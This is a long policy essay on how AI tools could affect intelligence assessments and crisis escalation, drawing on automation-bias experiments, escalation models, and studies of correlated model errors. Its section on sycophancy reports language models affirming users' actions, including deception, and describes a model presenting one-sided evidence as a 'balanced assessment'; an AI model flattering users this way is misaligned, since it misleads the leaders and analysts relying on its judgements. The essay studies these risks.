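| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
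|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts know when to check. The result fits, but the right-hand column is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully.

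People switched their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the source had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the source was still in testing. Confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

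The study offers some encouragement to an agency that wants to train its analysts, because participants with little confidence in their own ability used the AI's corrections more accurately if they knew more about AI. But it is a better guide to a radar operator's work than to an estimate of B's intent. Horowitz and Kahn chose a task that fairly junior military personnel would do, partly so that members of the public could stand in for them. A warning analyst has weeks instead of seconds, knows the subject, and has to defend the answer to colleagues. These differences might reduce automation bias, though an analyst with forty reports to read before a deadline may not have much more time per report than the participants had per aircraft.

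### Experts in a Taiwan crisis

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in which technology and regional specialists faced an invented Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The specialists immediately wanted to know more about how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table.

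Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down, because leaders have to authenticate and weigh everything it produces. Forged material would add to the delay. In the scenario, a false video showed Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, and the participants considered how public anger might limit the White House's choices even after the video was exposed as fake. A government that decides more slowly could lose the initiative, but its leaders could also gain time to question an assumption.

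The workshop is weak evidence that leaders would be this careful. The participants were not serving leaders, and they had no experience with the assistant because it didn't exist. A president who had used a system every morning for two years would probably ask fewer questions, whether or not it had proved reliable. Chivvis and Kavanagh don't say how many people took part, and they had no comparison group working without the assistant.

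They also thought the opposite could happen. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict either. The department that builds the system could also gain influence. If the defence ministry has the most money for AI, its assumptions may shape the advice the foreign ministry has to argue against.

People may also judge an adversary's machine more harshly than their own. The workshop's experts found Chinese moves much harder to interpret when they couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had chosen them. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate after an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than after an accident involving only a human operator. A's leader might therefore excuse an error by his own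 warning system but treat a malfunction in B's as a deliberate provocation.

Real planning exercises would be a better place to study how people treat a machine's judgement. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes one at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, in which an AI system had to build courses of action for a complex operational problem. The organisers of such an exercise could mix a few flawed proposals in with the sound ones and count how many of each the planners accepted.

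### Sycophancy and the loaded question

Automation bias concerns how much people defer to a machine, but a language model may also defer to its user. This tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. If people approved of 40% of the actions, for example, the models would approve of about 60%.

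In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a dispute. They also became more convinced they were right, yet they preferred the sycophantic model, according to a summary by Stanford (2026). That preference is a problem for any agency that chooses its tools by asking users which they like.

The study concerned personal dilemmas, so the 49% is not an estimate of how often a model would endorse a leader's view of B. Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, and a model may show one without another. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng (2025) noted that earlier work had mostly measured agreement with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". A model that rejects that claim might still tell a leader that his decision to mobilise was wise. An agency would need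 to test for both kinds of agreement, and for whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

Sycophancy in language models could reproduce an old failing of intelligence services, politicisation, in which someone bends intelligence to suit what leaders want to hear. People still argue over how far this affected the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Politicisation usually needs an analyst's cooperation. A manager who wants a paper saying that B is about to attack has to find somebody to write it, and that person can refuse, complain or insist on a dissenting footnote. With a language model, the manager can reword the question until it gives a suitable answer, without having to pressure anyone.

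Suppose A's file on B contains 20 independent reports. Ten are each twice as likely if B is preparing to attack as if it isn't, and the other ten are each half as likely. Together they leave the odds of attack unchanged. The manager asks for "the evidence that B is preparing to attack", and the model accurately summarises the first ten. A reader who took these for the whole file would multiply the odds by 1,024, turning a 0.1% chance of attack into about 51%.

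The model did what the manager asked here, so it was not being sycophantic. A sycophantic model could do the same damage in reply to a fairer question. The manager might ask whether B is preparing to attack, mention that he thinks so, and receive the same ten reports under the heading "balanced assessment".

Political pressure can also reach a model through its source material. In February 2026 the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports that an outside advisory board had identified, and described this as removing bias. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief examines the three reports that the agency published in redacted form and finds clear judgements, cited reporting and no policy advice. The reviewer fears that the retractions will teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable. Three reports out of 19 are too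 few to judge the board's work overall. But if an agency removes retracted reports from the archive its models search, or trains a model only on approved reports, the model's drafts could also favour the acceptable conclusions.

Leaders who question a system directly are the most exposed to slanted answers, since no analyst is there to notice that a question is loaded. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners who are building such a system, proposes tailoring intelligence to each reader but keeping the shared analysis of the threat separate from information about the reader until the last step. This is a sensible safeguard, provided the last step changes only which parts of the threat are explained and not how likely they are judged to be. Two ministers who ask whether the same adversary will attack should get the same probability.

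### Influence before the first draft

Reviewers mostly look for mistakes in a draft, but a model can shape an assessment before anyone drafts it. Suppose an analyst asks a model what might explain B's build-up. It suggests an exercise, a bluff, an attack and domestic trouble, and she sorts her reports under those four headings. She never considers that B might expect A to attack first. Even if she writes the whole assessment herself, a reviewer could check each sentence against its source without noticing the missing explanation.

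Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, published *Judgment Under Tempo* in the CIA's journal in 2026. He argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily read results can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He thinks these pressures seldom produce an immediate error. If he is right, an agency could speed up its drafting for a year, find no more mistakes than before, and wrongly conclude that it had lost nothing. Its analysts might have stopped writing "we do not know" because their screens update every ten minutes and they always have something to report.

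Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, writes in *AI and Expertise* that intelligence is itself a form of delegation. Leaders can't sit in on another government's deliberations, so they hand the work of observing the world and making sense of it to an intelligence service. Seen this way, an analyst who asks a model what a set of reports means is passing on work the leader delegated to her. The leader can ask her why she believes B is bluffing. If her honest answer is that the model's summary seemed convincing, he has unknowingly delegated his judgement to the model as well.

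He could ask the model for its reasons, as the experts in the Taiwan workshop wanted to. But the practitioners in The Cipher Brief warn that a model's account of its reasoning doesn't reliably show why it reached a conclusion. An explanation may help A's analysts check the evidence, since they can look up every report it mentions, but it shouldn't reassure them that they know what produced the number.

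### How AI could recover dissent

The same tools could widen an analyst's view if used differently. A team short of time tends to settle on the first plausible explanation. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI could help by criticising the preferred strategy, proposing unusual ideas and checking for missing alternatives. An analyst could ask for ten explanations of B's build-up instead of four, then ask what evidence would distinguish them. A junior analyst might raise a doubt with a machine that she would hesitate to raise with her manager.

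AI could also preserve disagreements that now disappear. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief point out that finished reports usually omit an analyst's rejected hypotheses, doubts about sources and contingency plans. They propose recording these judgements as analysts make them, in a form that software can search and link to later evidence. Readers could then examine the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

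Israel's leaders could have used such a record in October 1973, when they didn't know how many of their analysts expected war. In A, a leader who read "roughly even chance" could see the 65% and the 40% behind it and ask both sides for their reasons.

This is the strongest argument for AI in analysis, because the machine would keep human judgements that coordination now discards. AI isn't strictly necessary for this, as somebody could have shown Israel's leaders the analysts' opinions on paper. But software makes it practical to keep thousands of such judgements and find the relevant ones in a crisis. The practitioners acknowledge that their approach doesn't yet have a long track record.

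Dissent generated by a machine is worth less than dissent recovered from human analysts. When five experienced analysts expect war, their agreement is evidence because each has weighed years of reporting. A model will write as many arguments for war as someone requests, so the number of arguments is not evidence that war is likely. A leader who receives a well-written counterargument with every estimate may also soon stop reading the counterarguments.

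### Labels, records and devil's advocates

Labelling a machine's work, as NGA does, is a weak defence against automation bias because the label can raise trust as easily as lower it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, describing an AI as extensively tested made people slightly more likely to follow it, by a little under two percentage points, even though the researchers varied the correctness of its advice separately. The label "Drafted by an accredited model" might have the same effect on A's leader.

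A label such as "AI-assisted" also doesn't show what the machine contributed. A reader would learn more from a note that an analyst put the chance of attack at 20% before seeing the model's estimate and at 35% afterwards. The Cipher Brief's case for reforming analytic practice warns that analytic standards can become a performance disconnected from the mission. The same could happen with labels, because analysts could easily learn to tick "AI-assisted" on everything.

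Recording prompts deals more directly with the loaded question. A reviewer who can see that the manager asked only for evidence of an attack will know why the summary is one-sided. The record should also include the material the analyst gave the model. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor, an engineer at an AI contractor, notes that when an analyst pastes in part of a report, her reviewer doesn't know what she left out. He would also record which of the AI's proposals the analyst accepted or rejected. His company sells to intelligence agencies, but an agency could adopt the idea without buying anything from the company.

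Reviewers won't have time to read every prompt, but for an important judgement they could have software ask the question again, once in neutral words and once in words that favour the opposite answer. If the estimated chance of attack moves from 15% to 45% with the wording, the model's estimate is unreliable. This check would expose sycophancy in an agency's assessments, but not in a leader's private conversation with a chatbot unless the system ran it automatically.

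Intelligence agencies used structured dissent before they had AI tools. After the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to argue against accepted views, and James Marchio's article in *Studies in Intelligence* (2023) covers how devil's advocates were introduced in American analysis after the same war. The practice addresses groupthink, but colleagues can discount a devil's advocate because they know it is his job to disagree. An AI model makes the exercise easier to run but does not solve that problem. If a model wrote the draft, a different model should critique it.

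A simpler form of dissent is to have analysts write down their own hypotheses and probability estimate before they see the model's. This protects explanations the model missed, which are easiest to lose at this stage, but it won't stop analysts from changing their minds for bad reasons. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. No group saw the advice first, so the study can't show how much the order helps.

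### Whether several models make the same mistakes

Consulting several models can catch one model's errors only if the others make different ones. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. In one of its datasets, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Actual agreement was substantially higher, and two closely related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time.

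Models from the same developer agreed more, as did models of similar size or design. An agency can avoid that by buying from different companies. The study also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, which is harder to avoid. An agency that picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less independence than it expects. The White House's requirement for several suppliers protects agencies against losing one of them, but protects them less against a mistake that all the suppliers' models make.

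*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how much shared errors can matter in a specialised subject, whereas *Correlated Errors* looked at general questions and job applications. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the majority vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

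Answering legal multiple-choice questions is very different from judging intent, but B's government writes its cover stories to be attractive, as examiners often do with wrong options. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the loss of different ways of thinking when everyone relies on similar models. They worry that nobody will then be left to recognise what the models can't.

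Several models are useful if analysts don't count their answers as independent votes. When the answers differ, an analyst should find out which report or assumption causes the difference. When they match, she should raise her confidence only a little. An agency could work out how much by checking how often the models were wrong on the same past questions. It should also keep some analysts who work from the original reports without any model, since their mistakes are the most likely to differ from the models' mistakes.

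### Audits and scored forecasts

An audit after a failure can trace a bad judgement to the prompt, the source or the analyst who accepted it, but an audit of a warning failure may come after a war has started. An agency can learn sooner by planting errors in practice drafts, such as one informant counted as two sources, an omitted dissent or a "likely" that the evidence doesn't support. It could give some analysts the faulty AI draft and others only the underlying reports, then compare their assessments. If the planted errors appear only in the first group's assessments, the agency has measured its own automation bias. The errors would have to be kept out of anything that A's leader might read.

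Scored forecasts can show whether reliance is well placed. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief propose preserving each judgement as the analyst made it and giving it a Brier score once the outcome is known. Mandel and Barnes had already scored Canadian intelligence forecasts without such a system, so the practitioners are overstating when they claim it makes analytic accuracy measurable for the first time. But recording judgements automatically would make scoring much easier.

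To learn how analysts rely on a model, the agency should record three probabilities for each question: the analyst's first, the model's, and the analyst's final one. Suppose an analyst starts at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 80%, and settles on 50%. Her Brier score worsens from 0.04 to 0.25 if the event doesn't happen, and improves from 0.64 to 0.25 if it does. After several hundred questions about summits, exercises and sanctions, the agency would know whether the model's advice generally helps her and whether she ignores it when she shouldn't.

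Good scores on sanctions forecasts wouldn't prove that an analyst relies on the model sensibly in the last week before a possible war. The scores also can't account for an explanation that nobody thought to forecast. A permanent record of forecasts may make analysts more timid, since anyone who disagrees with colleagues and turns out wrong will have a bad score on file. An agency could reduce that effect by using analysts' first probabilities to study its tools and keeping them out of promotion files.

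## How an assessment alone can escalate or calm a crisis

An intelligence estimate can change a crisis because a leader who reads it may do something he would not otherwise have done. The adversary's leaders then respond to what he did, usually without knowing which judgement lay behind it.

### From estimate to action

An assessment can escalate a crisis most directly by prompting pre-emption, which means attacking because the other side seems about to attack. According to a 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, if a state's assessments suggest that a nuclear attack is imminent, a strike on the opponent's nuclear forces may look like its best option, whether or not the assessments are right. In Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a collection of policy briefs, the lawyer Ashley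 Deeks argues that a use of force based on an AI error would probably be unlawful unless the error was honest and objectively reasonable, or another recognised excuse applied.

In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects the other side to be stronger later, even if the other side has no plan to attack. In Fearon's $100 example, war was worth $30 to a state with an even chance of winning, after subtracting its $20 cost. Suppose A's analysts forecast that B's rearmament will cut A's chance to 30% within five years. War would then be worth only $10 to A, and B could demand a much larger share. B might promise now to be generous later, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was strong. If software had overstated B's tank production, A might fight to avoid a decline that was never coming. Even a perfect reading of B's present intentions would not remove the danger, because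 A fears what a stronger B might want.

Leaders order alerts and mobilisations on much weaker evidence than they would need to order an attack. In the earlier calculation, a 2% chance of attack justified calling up A's reserves, but that calculation left out B's reaction. If B takes the call-up as preparation for an attack, B may become more likely to attack.

An assessment can escalate a rivalry over years by prompting arms purchases. In the late 1950s, American analysts projected that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, a new estimate based partly on satellite photographs put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, but the United States was already expanding its own missile force. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that powers now compete over AI in the same way, each buying it for fear of falling behind.

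A government can also respond to an estimate by abandoning talks. In the earlier case, B has a 70% chance of attacking if A refuses its demand, and almost certainly won't attack if A gives in. Suppose A's analysts wrongly report that B has decided to attack whatever A does. A's leader sees no point in negotiating and breaks off the talks, and B attacks. The estimate then looks correct, and would count as a success in the record used to train a model.

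In the terms of SIPRI's paper, this would be inadvertent escalation, because A did not expect its action to bring on the war. Escalation can also be deliberate, or accidental if it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. Zatsepina concentrates on inadvertent escalation because it can happen without a technical failure. A system can work as its designers intended and still misread a signal.

### Jervis's two models

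Whether an alarming assessment does good or harm depends on what the adversary wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out this problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) by contrasting a spiral model with a deterrence model.

In the spiral model, two states, A and B, both mainly want to be safe. A arms itself because it is afraid, B feels less safe and arms too, and A takes B's response as proof of hostility. A's leaders know they mean no harm and assume B knows it too, so they can't see what B has to fear. Threats make the spiral worse, while reassurance can end it. The usual example is Europe before 1914.

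In the deterrence model, B wants something that belongs to A and is watching for weakness. Concessions encourage B, while firmness restrains it, a lesson many people drew from British and French dealings with Hitler in the 1930s. The two models lead to opposite policies, and much of the difference between them is in what they assume about the other side's intentions.

Some invented numbers show what this does to an estimate. Suppose the chance that B attacks depends on B's motive and on A's response as follows:

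| A's response | If B is mainly afraid | If B mainly wants the province |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise | 50% | 20% |
| Hold back and reassure B | 10% | 70% |

An assessment that persuades A to mobilise cuts the chance of attack by 50 percentage points if B wants the province, and raises it by 40 points if B is afraid. If A's analysts think the two motives equally likely, the chance of attack is 35% if A mobilises and 40% if it holds back. An estimate of "about 40%" would be roughly right either way, so it would barely help A's leader choose. He needs the probability that B is acting out of fear. If he cares only about avoiding an attack, he should hold back once that probability exceeds about 56%.

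Tanks and reservists are weak evidence of an adversary's motive, since a frightened state and a greedy one both gather them. A language model that leans towards hostile readings would push the state it advises towards mobilising in both cases, and one that leans towards charitable readings would push that state towards reassurance, so neither lean is safe in itself.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

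Fear can also start a war that neither side wants. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other will shoot first out of the same fear.

In a simple example, A and B each lose 60 by striking first, 100 by being struck, and nothing if there is peace. These numbers are assumed to show the mechanism, and nobody has measured them. If a side puts the chance of being attacked at p, its expected loss from waiting is 100 × p. That reaches 60, the loss from striking first, when p is 0.6, so each side strikes once its estimate reaches that level.

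Each side thinks the other might attack for reasons of its own, which accounts for 0.2. It also thinks that the other is more likely to attack the more it fears being attacked, which adds half of the other side's estimate:

A's estimate = 0.2 + 0.5 × B's estimate

B's estimate = 0.2 + 0.5 × A's estimate

If the two estimates are equal, each is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. That is a nervous peace, but both sides wait.

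Now let each side use a warning system that adds a constant amount to its estimate, or subtracts one:

| What the systems do | A's estimate | B's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither strikes |
| Both add 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Both strike |
| Both subtract 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Neither strikes |
| Only A's adds 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | Neither strikes |
| Only A's adds 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A strikes |

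A shared error of 0.1 raises both estimates by 0.2, because each side reacts to the other's alarm as well as to its own system. The estimates rise from 0.4 to 0.5, then to 0.55 and 0.575, and approach 0.6. If the shared error were 0.12 instead, they would pass 0.6 on the third step. Officials in both capitals would see a series of modest increases, each justified by a real change in the other side's behaviour, and no number would look obviously faulty.

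Both systems could plausibly err in the same direction, because different companies' models share many of their errors and buyers in A and B may well have access to the same commercial models. A bias that an agency would tolerate in its own system could be dangerous if the adversary's system has it too.

The result depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If each took on only a fifth of the other's estimate, with the first term adjusted so that both still settled at 0.4, adding 0.1 on both sides would bring them to about 0.53, and both would wait. If each took on four-fifths, with the same starting point of 0.4, the same error would bring both to 0.9. An experienced leader who refuses to be frightened by the other side's fear is therefore a safeguard, and so is a military force that can survive a first strike. If A and B dispersed their aircraft so that being struck meant a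 loss of 75 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 60 ÷ 75 = 0.8, and estimates of 0.6 would not start a war.

In reality, A can't read B's estimate and has to infer it from B's actions, which adds delay and further errors. The example also assumes that the two leaders never talk and can only wait or attack. Real leaders have been more reluctant to strike first than a rule of this kind would suggest. Still, a crisis between two frightened states can multiply the effect of a small bias in an estimate.

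### Synthetic foresight

Scholars of nuclear crises have begun to write about "synthetic foresight", meaning future scenarios that generative AI produces and that leaders may come to treat as forecasts. They see three ways it could make a crisis less stable.

Repetition may make extreme scenarios familiar. Analysts have usually been slow to predict rare disasters, because such predictions are nearly always wrong and embarrass whoever made them. Embarrassment doesn't restrain a model, which can generate scenarios of nuclear war every day. If one outcome keeps appearing in simulations of a naval incident near Taiwan, planners may start to prepare for it as though the repetition were evidence that it is likely.

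Software may also attach a hostile motive to an ambiguous act. In June 2025, after American forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Iran gave notice beforehand, nobody was killed, and American officials took the attack as a sign that Iran wanted to stop there. A program that sorted events into "aggressive" and "peaceful" might have recorded the attack as aggressive and raised its estimate of the chance of another. Researchers could easily test whether a current language model would make that mistake by giving it the facts as they stood that evening.

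Finally, simulations may shape what both sides do. A's system forecasts an attack, so A disperses its aircraft. B's system classifies the dispersal as preparation for a strike, and B readies its missiles. A's system then raises its estimate of the probability of an attack. The arithmetic is the same as in the previous example, except that machines supply the numbers. This is the most convincing of the three arguments because neither side has to be unusually gullible when each is reacting to something the other has really done.

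The argument about familiarity is weaker. American strategists imagined nuclear wars in great detail from the 1950s on, but leaders did not become noticeably more willing to fight one. All three arguments are still theoretical. Their supporters illustrate them with fictional crises, which can show that a sequence of events is possible but not how likely it is.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay defends the use of simulation. He runs language models through hundreds of versions of a crisis, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, to map possible routes to escalation rather than to predict what will happen. In his simulations, nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war in one region, well before its own survival was in question, and it usually stayed limited. He reports that exercises with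 human players produced similar results. However, he also gave the models material from war games, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two sets of results were independent.

Keay's distinction between mapping and predicting is a good one for researchers to observe, but it may be lost on someone being briefed. If A's leader hears that 40 of 100 simulations ended in war, he will probably remember that as a 40% chance of war.

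### Empathy, caution and time

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler think AI could help leaders see a crisis from the other side. Their brief in Erskine's collection builds on the concept of "security dilemma sensibility". A leader with this sensibility is open to the possibility that the adversary is acting out of fear, and recognises that his own actions may have contributed to that fear. AI might encourage this by finding patterns in past and current behaviour that analysts overlook. Holmes and Wheeler explore this through thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983.

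Country A's analysts might ask a model to write the estimate that country B's intelligence service would produce about A. The estimate could list A's reserve exercises, its new missiles and the speech in which A's defence minister called the border temporary. A tired team in A could easily forget these, partly because they know the speech was aimed at voters. The model doesn't need to feel anything to produce the list, so its lack of emotion is not much of an objection to using it this way.

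Zatsepina doubts that AI would calm many crises. She argues that the hopeful scenarios depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. This objection applies to shared systems, such as joint monitoring, but a state can use its own model to assess what a rival might fear without the rival's trust or permission. Her stronger objection is that governments have kept many near misses secret, so a model learns about nuclear restraint from an incomplete record without anyone knowing what is missing.

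Jervis raises a harder problem for Holmes and Wheeler. Looking for fear behind an adversary's actions is right when two states are caught in a spiral of mutual fear, but it may be dangerous when one of them wants territory. Almost any build-up can be explained as defensive, and a language model will write a fluent explanation of that kind on request. Analysts would do better to ask for two explanations, one based on fear and one on greed, and then look for evidence that fits only one of them. Holmes and Wheeler also warn that heavy reliance on AI could depersonalise diplomacy, since trust often grows from face-to-face meetings. Yarhi-Milo's cases support them on the power of such meetings, although meetings can also mislead, as when Chamberlain trusted Hitler's private assurances.

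Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives a different reason for hope: people may respond to the risks of AI with caution. Militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep their options open, so both have reasons to keep an unproven algorithm away from decisions about nuclear war. He expects the temptation to use one anyway to be greatest for states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The dispersed aircraft in the A and B example reduce that temptation, because a state that can survive a first strike has less need for AI to speed up its response.

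Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a new technology. At first people trust it too much, then accidents or disappointment lead them to trust it too little, and with experience their trust comes to match its performance. He thinks the danger to stability is greatest in the first period. He suggests that a little too much doubt could be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias. He acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether AI will make nuclear crises more or less stable.

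Faster warning can also give leaders more time to decide. If software recognises a missile launch sooner, Horowitz notes, a leader has longer to think and is under less pressure to strike in response to a false alarm. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) likewise argues that AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it extends the time for a decision. For A and B, the gain would be weeks instead of minutes. Three extra weeks would let A's leader send an envoy, ask a neutral country to mediate, or invite B to explain its build-up before B's leader had committed himself in public.

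However, time saved in detection can be lost at other stages of the response. If A's generals know that the software takes only five minutes, they may plan to respond in ten.

Analysis has reportedly calmed at least one crisis. During a recent confrontation between India and Pakistan, analytic tools reportedly helped clarify what was happening at Pakistani military bases, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. The report doesn't establish that anyone was about to make that mistake, or that a human analyst with the same images would have made it. But this use of the technology is plausible, because the question was largely about physical activity at the bases.

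Benjamin Zala, also in Erskine's collection, would limit what governments do with AI-assisted warning. He gives priority to uses such as working out how to move forces out of an attack's path and checking compliance with arms control agreements. This is sensible, because if A moves its aircraft on a false alarm, it loses some fuel, whereas a first strike can't be undone. But B may see the aircraft leave and wonder why, so even a defensive move is safest if A has announced it or made it routine.

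### Exposed bluffs and invited attacks

A better assessment can also let a government stand firm without mobilising. Suppose A puts the chance of attack at 40% and is close to handing over the border province. New analysis of rail traffic then shows that the trains B has been openly sending towards the border are mostly empty. If empty trains are six times as likely when B is bluffing as when it is preparing to attack, the odds of attack fall from 2:3 to 1:9, or a 10% chance. A can refuse the demand, keep its reserves at home and let B end its exercise without losing face.

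Warning doesn't always restrain the other side. In the autumn of 2021, American officials knew enough about Russia's plans for Ukraine to send the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow in November to warn of the consequences. The United States also published some of what it had learned, but Russia invaded anyway. Months of notice gave Washington time to prepare its allies and rebut pretexts for the war, but warning Moscow could prevent the invasion only if Putin was still open to persuasion.

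An assessment that understates a threat can cause an attack that an accurate one would have deterred. In the two-sided example, systems that subtract 0.1 bring both estimates down to 0.2, which is an improvement only if neither side wants a war. Suppose instead that B would gain 50 by attacking an unprepared A and lose 30 by attacking a prepared one. If A's system is sound and leaves it unprepared 30% of the time, B expects 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 30 = −6 from attacking, so it holds back. If a calming bias leaves A unprepared 90% of the time, B expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 30 = 42, so it attacks.

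Stalin made a mistake of this kind in 1941. He received many warnings that Germany was about to invade, but he suspected that some were British attempts to draw him into the war, and he held back his commanders' preparations for fear of provoking Hitler. Hitler had already decided to attack, so this restraint, which would have been wise in a spiral of mutual fear, helped leave Soviet forces badly unprepared on 22 June.

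An agency can't make a warning system safe by tuning it to be reassuring. It also can't rely on a rival's unpreparedness to keep the peace, because an army that isn't preparing for war may reassure a frightened neighbour but tempt an ambitious one to attack.

### Whether leaders act on estimates

All of this assumes that leaders act on what their intelligence services tell them. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) predicts that existing AI systems will influence decisions on whether and when states go to war. But a biased estimate may do little harm if estimates in general have little influence on leaders.

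The October 2002 estimate on Iraq is the most frequently cited case, but it is a poor example of an assessment causing a war. Vice President Dick Cheney had already said publicly in August that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks, after Democratic senators asked for one in September. Paul Pillar, who was then the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, later argued that the administration used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made.

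The estimate may still have mattered. Congress voted to authorise force within two weeks of receiving it, and some members might have voted differently if the agencies had said they didn't know whether Iraq had such weapons. The administration also used intelligence to persuade allies and the public. The estimate's more reassuring judgement, that Iraq seemed for the time being to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, had much less effect. An estimate may do more to help a leader carry out a policy than to choose one, and the parts that support the policy will have more influence than the rest.

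In 2007 American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that this tied his hands, because he could not explain a military attack on the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. Bush may have wanted to shift responsibility for the decision, but his account is credible because the public release of the main judgements would have made them politically difficult to ignore.

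In March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that US intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. Asked about this in June, President Trump said he didn't care what she said and that he thought Iran was very close to having a bomb. Days later, American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites. By then, Gabbard was saying that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it chose to.

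Trump overrode the judgement about intent, but he still had some intelligence to act on. Gabbard had also testified that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was at its highest level and unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. A leader who fears what an adversary could soon do may attack even if his analysts are confident that it has not decided to do it. That is the logic of preventive war, and it makes errors about capability at least as dangerous as errors about intent. Israel was also making a more alarming case than the American agencies were, so Trump had another assessment to prefer. AI makes such alternatives easier to produce, and a leader who dislikes his agencies' estimate will soon be able to get a polished one elsewhere in an afternoon.

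These cases suggest that an estimate has the most influence when a leader is undecided, when a legislature or ally also has to agree, or when ignoring it would become public. It has the least when the leader has a settled view of the adversary. A machine's bias would therefore matter in some crises and not in others. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or widen a war. The routes described here partly fill that gap, but no public record shows an AI-written estimate leading a government to follow any of them.

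### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China have begun to discuss such risks. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the Trump administration's preferred name for talks about advanced AI, and that the White House said it would meet by November. China welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

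By 11 November the dialogue existed, but officials were still setting up the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct line for either side to promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was quoting a public speech. Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

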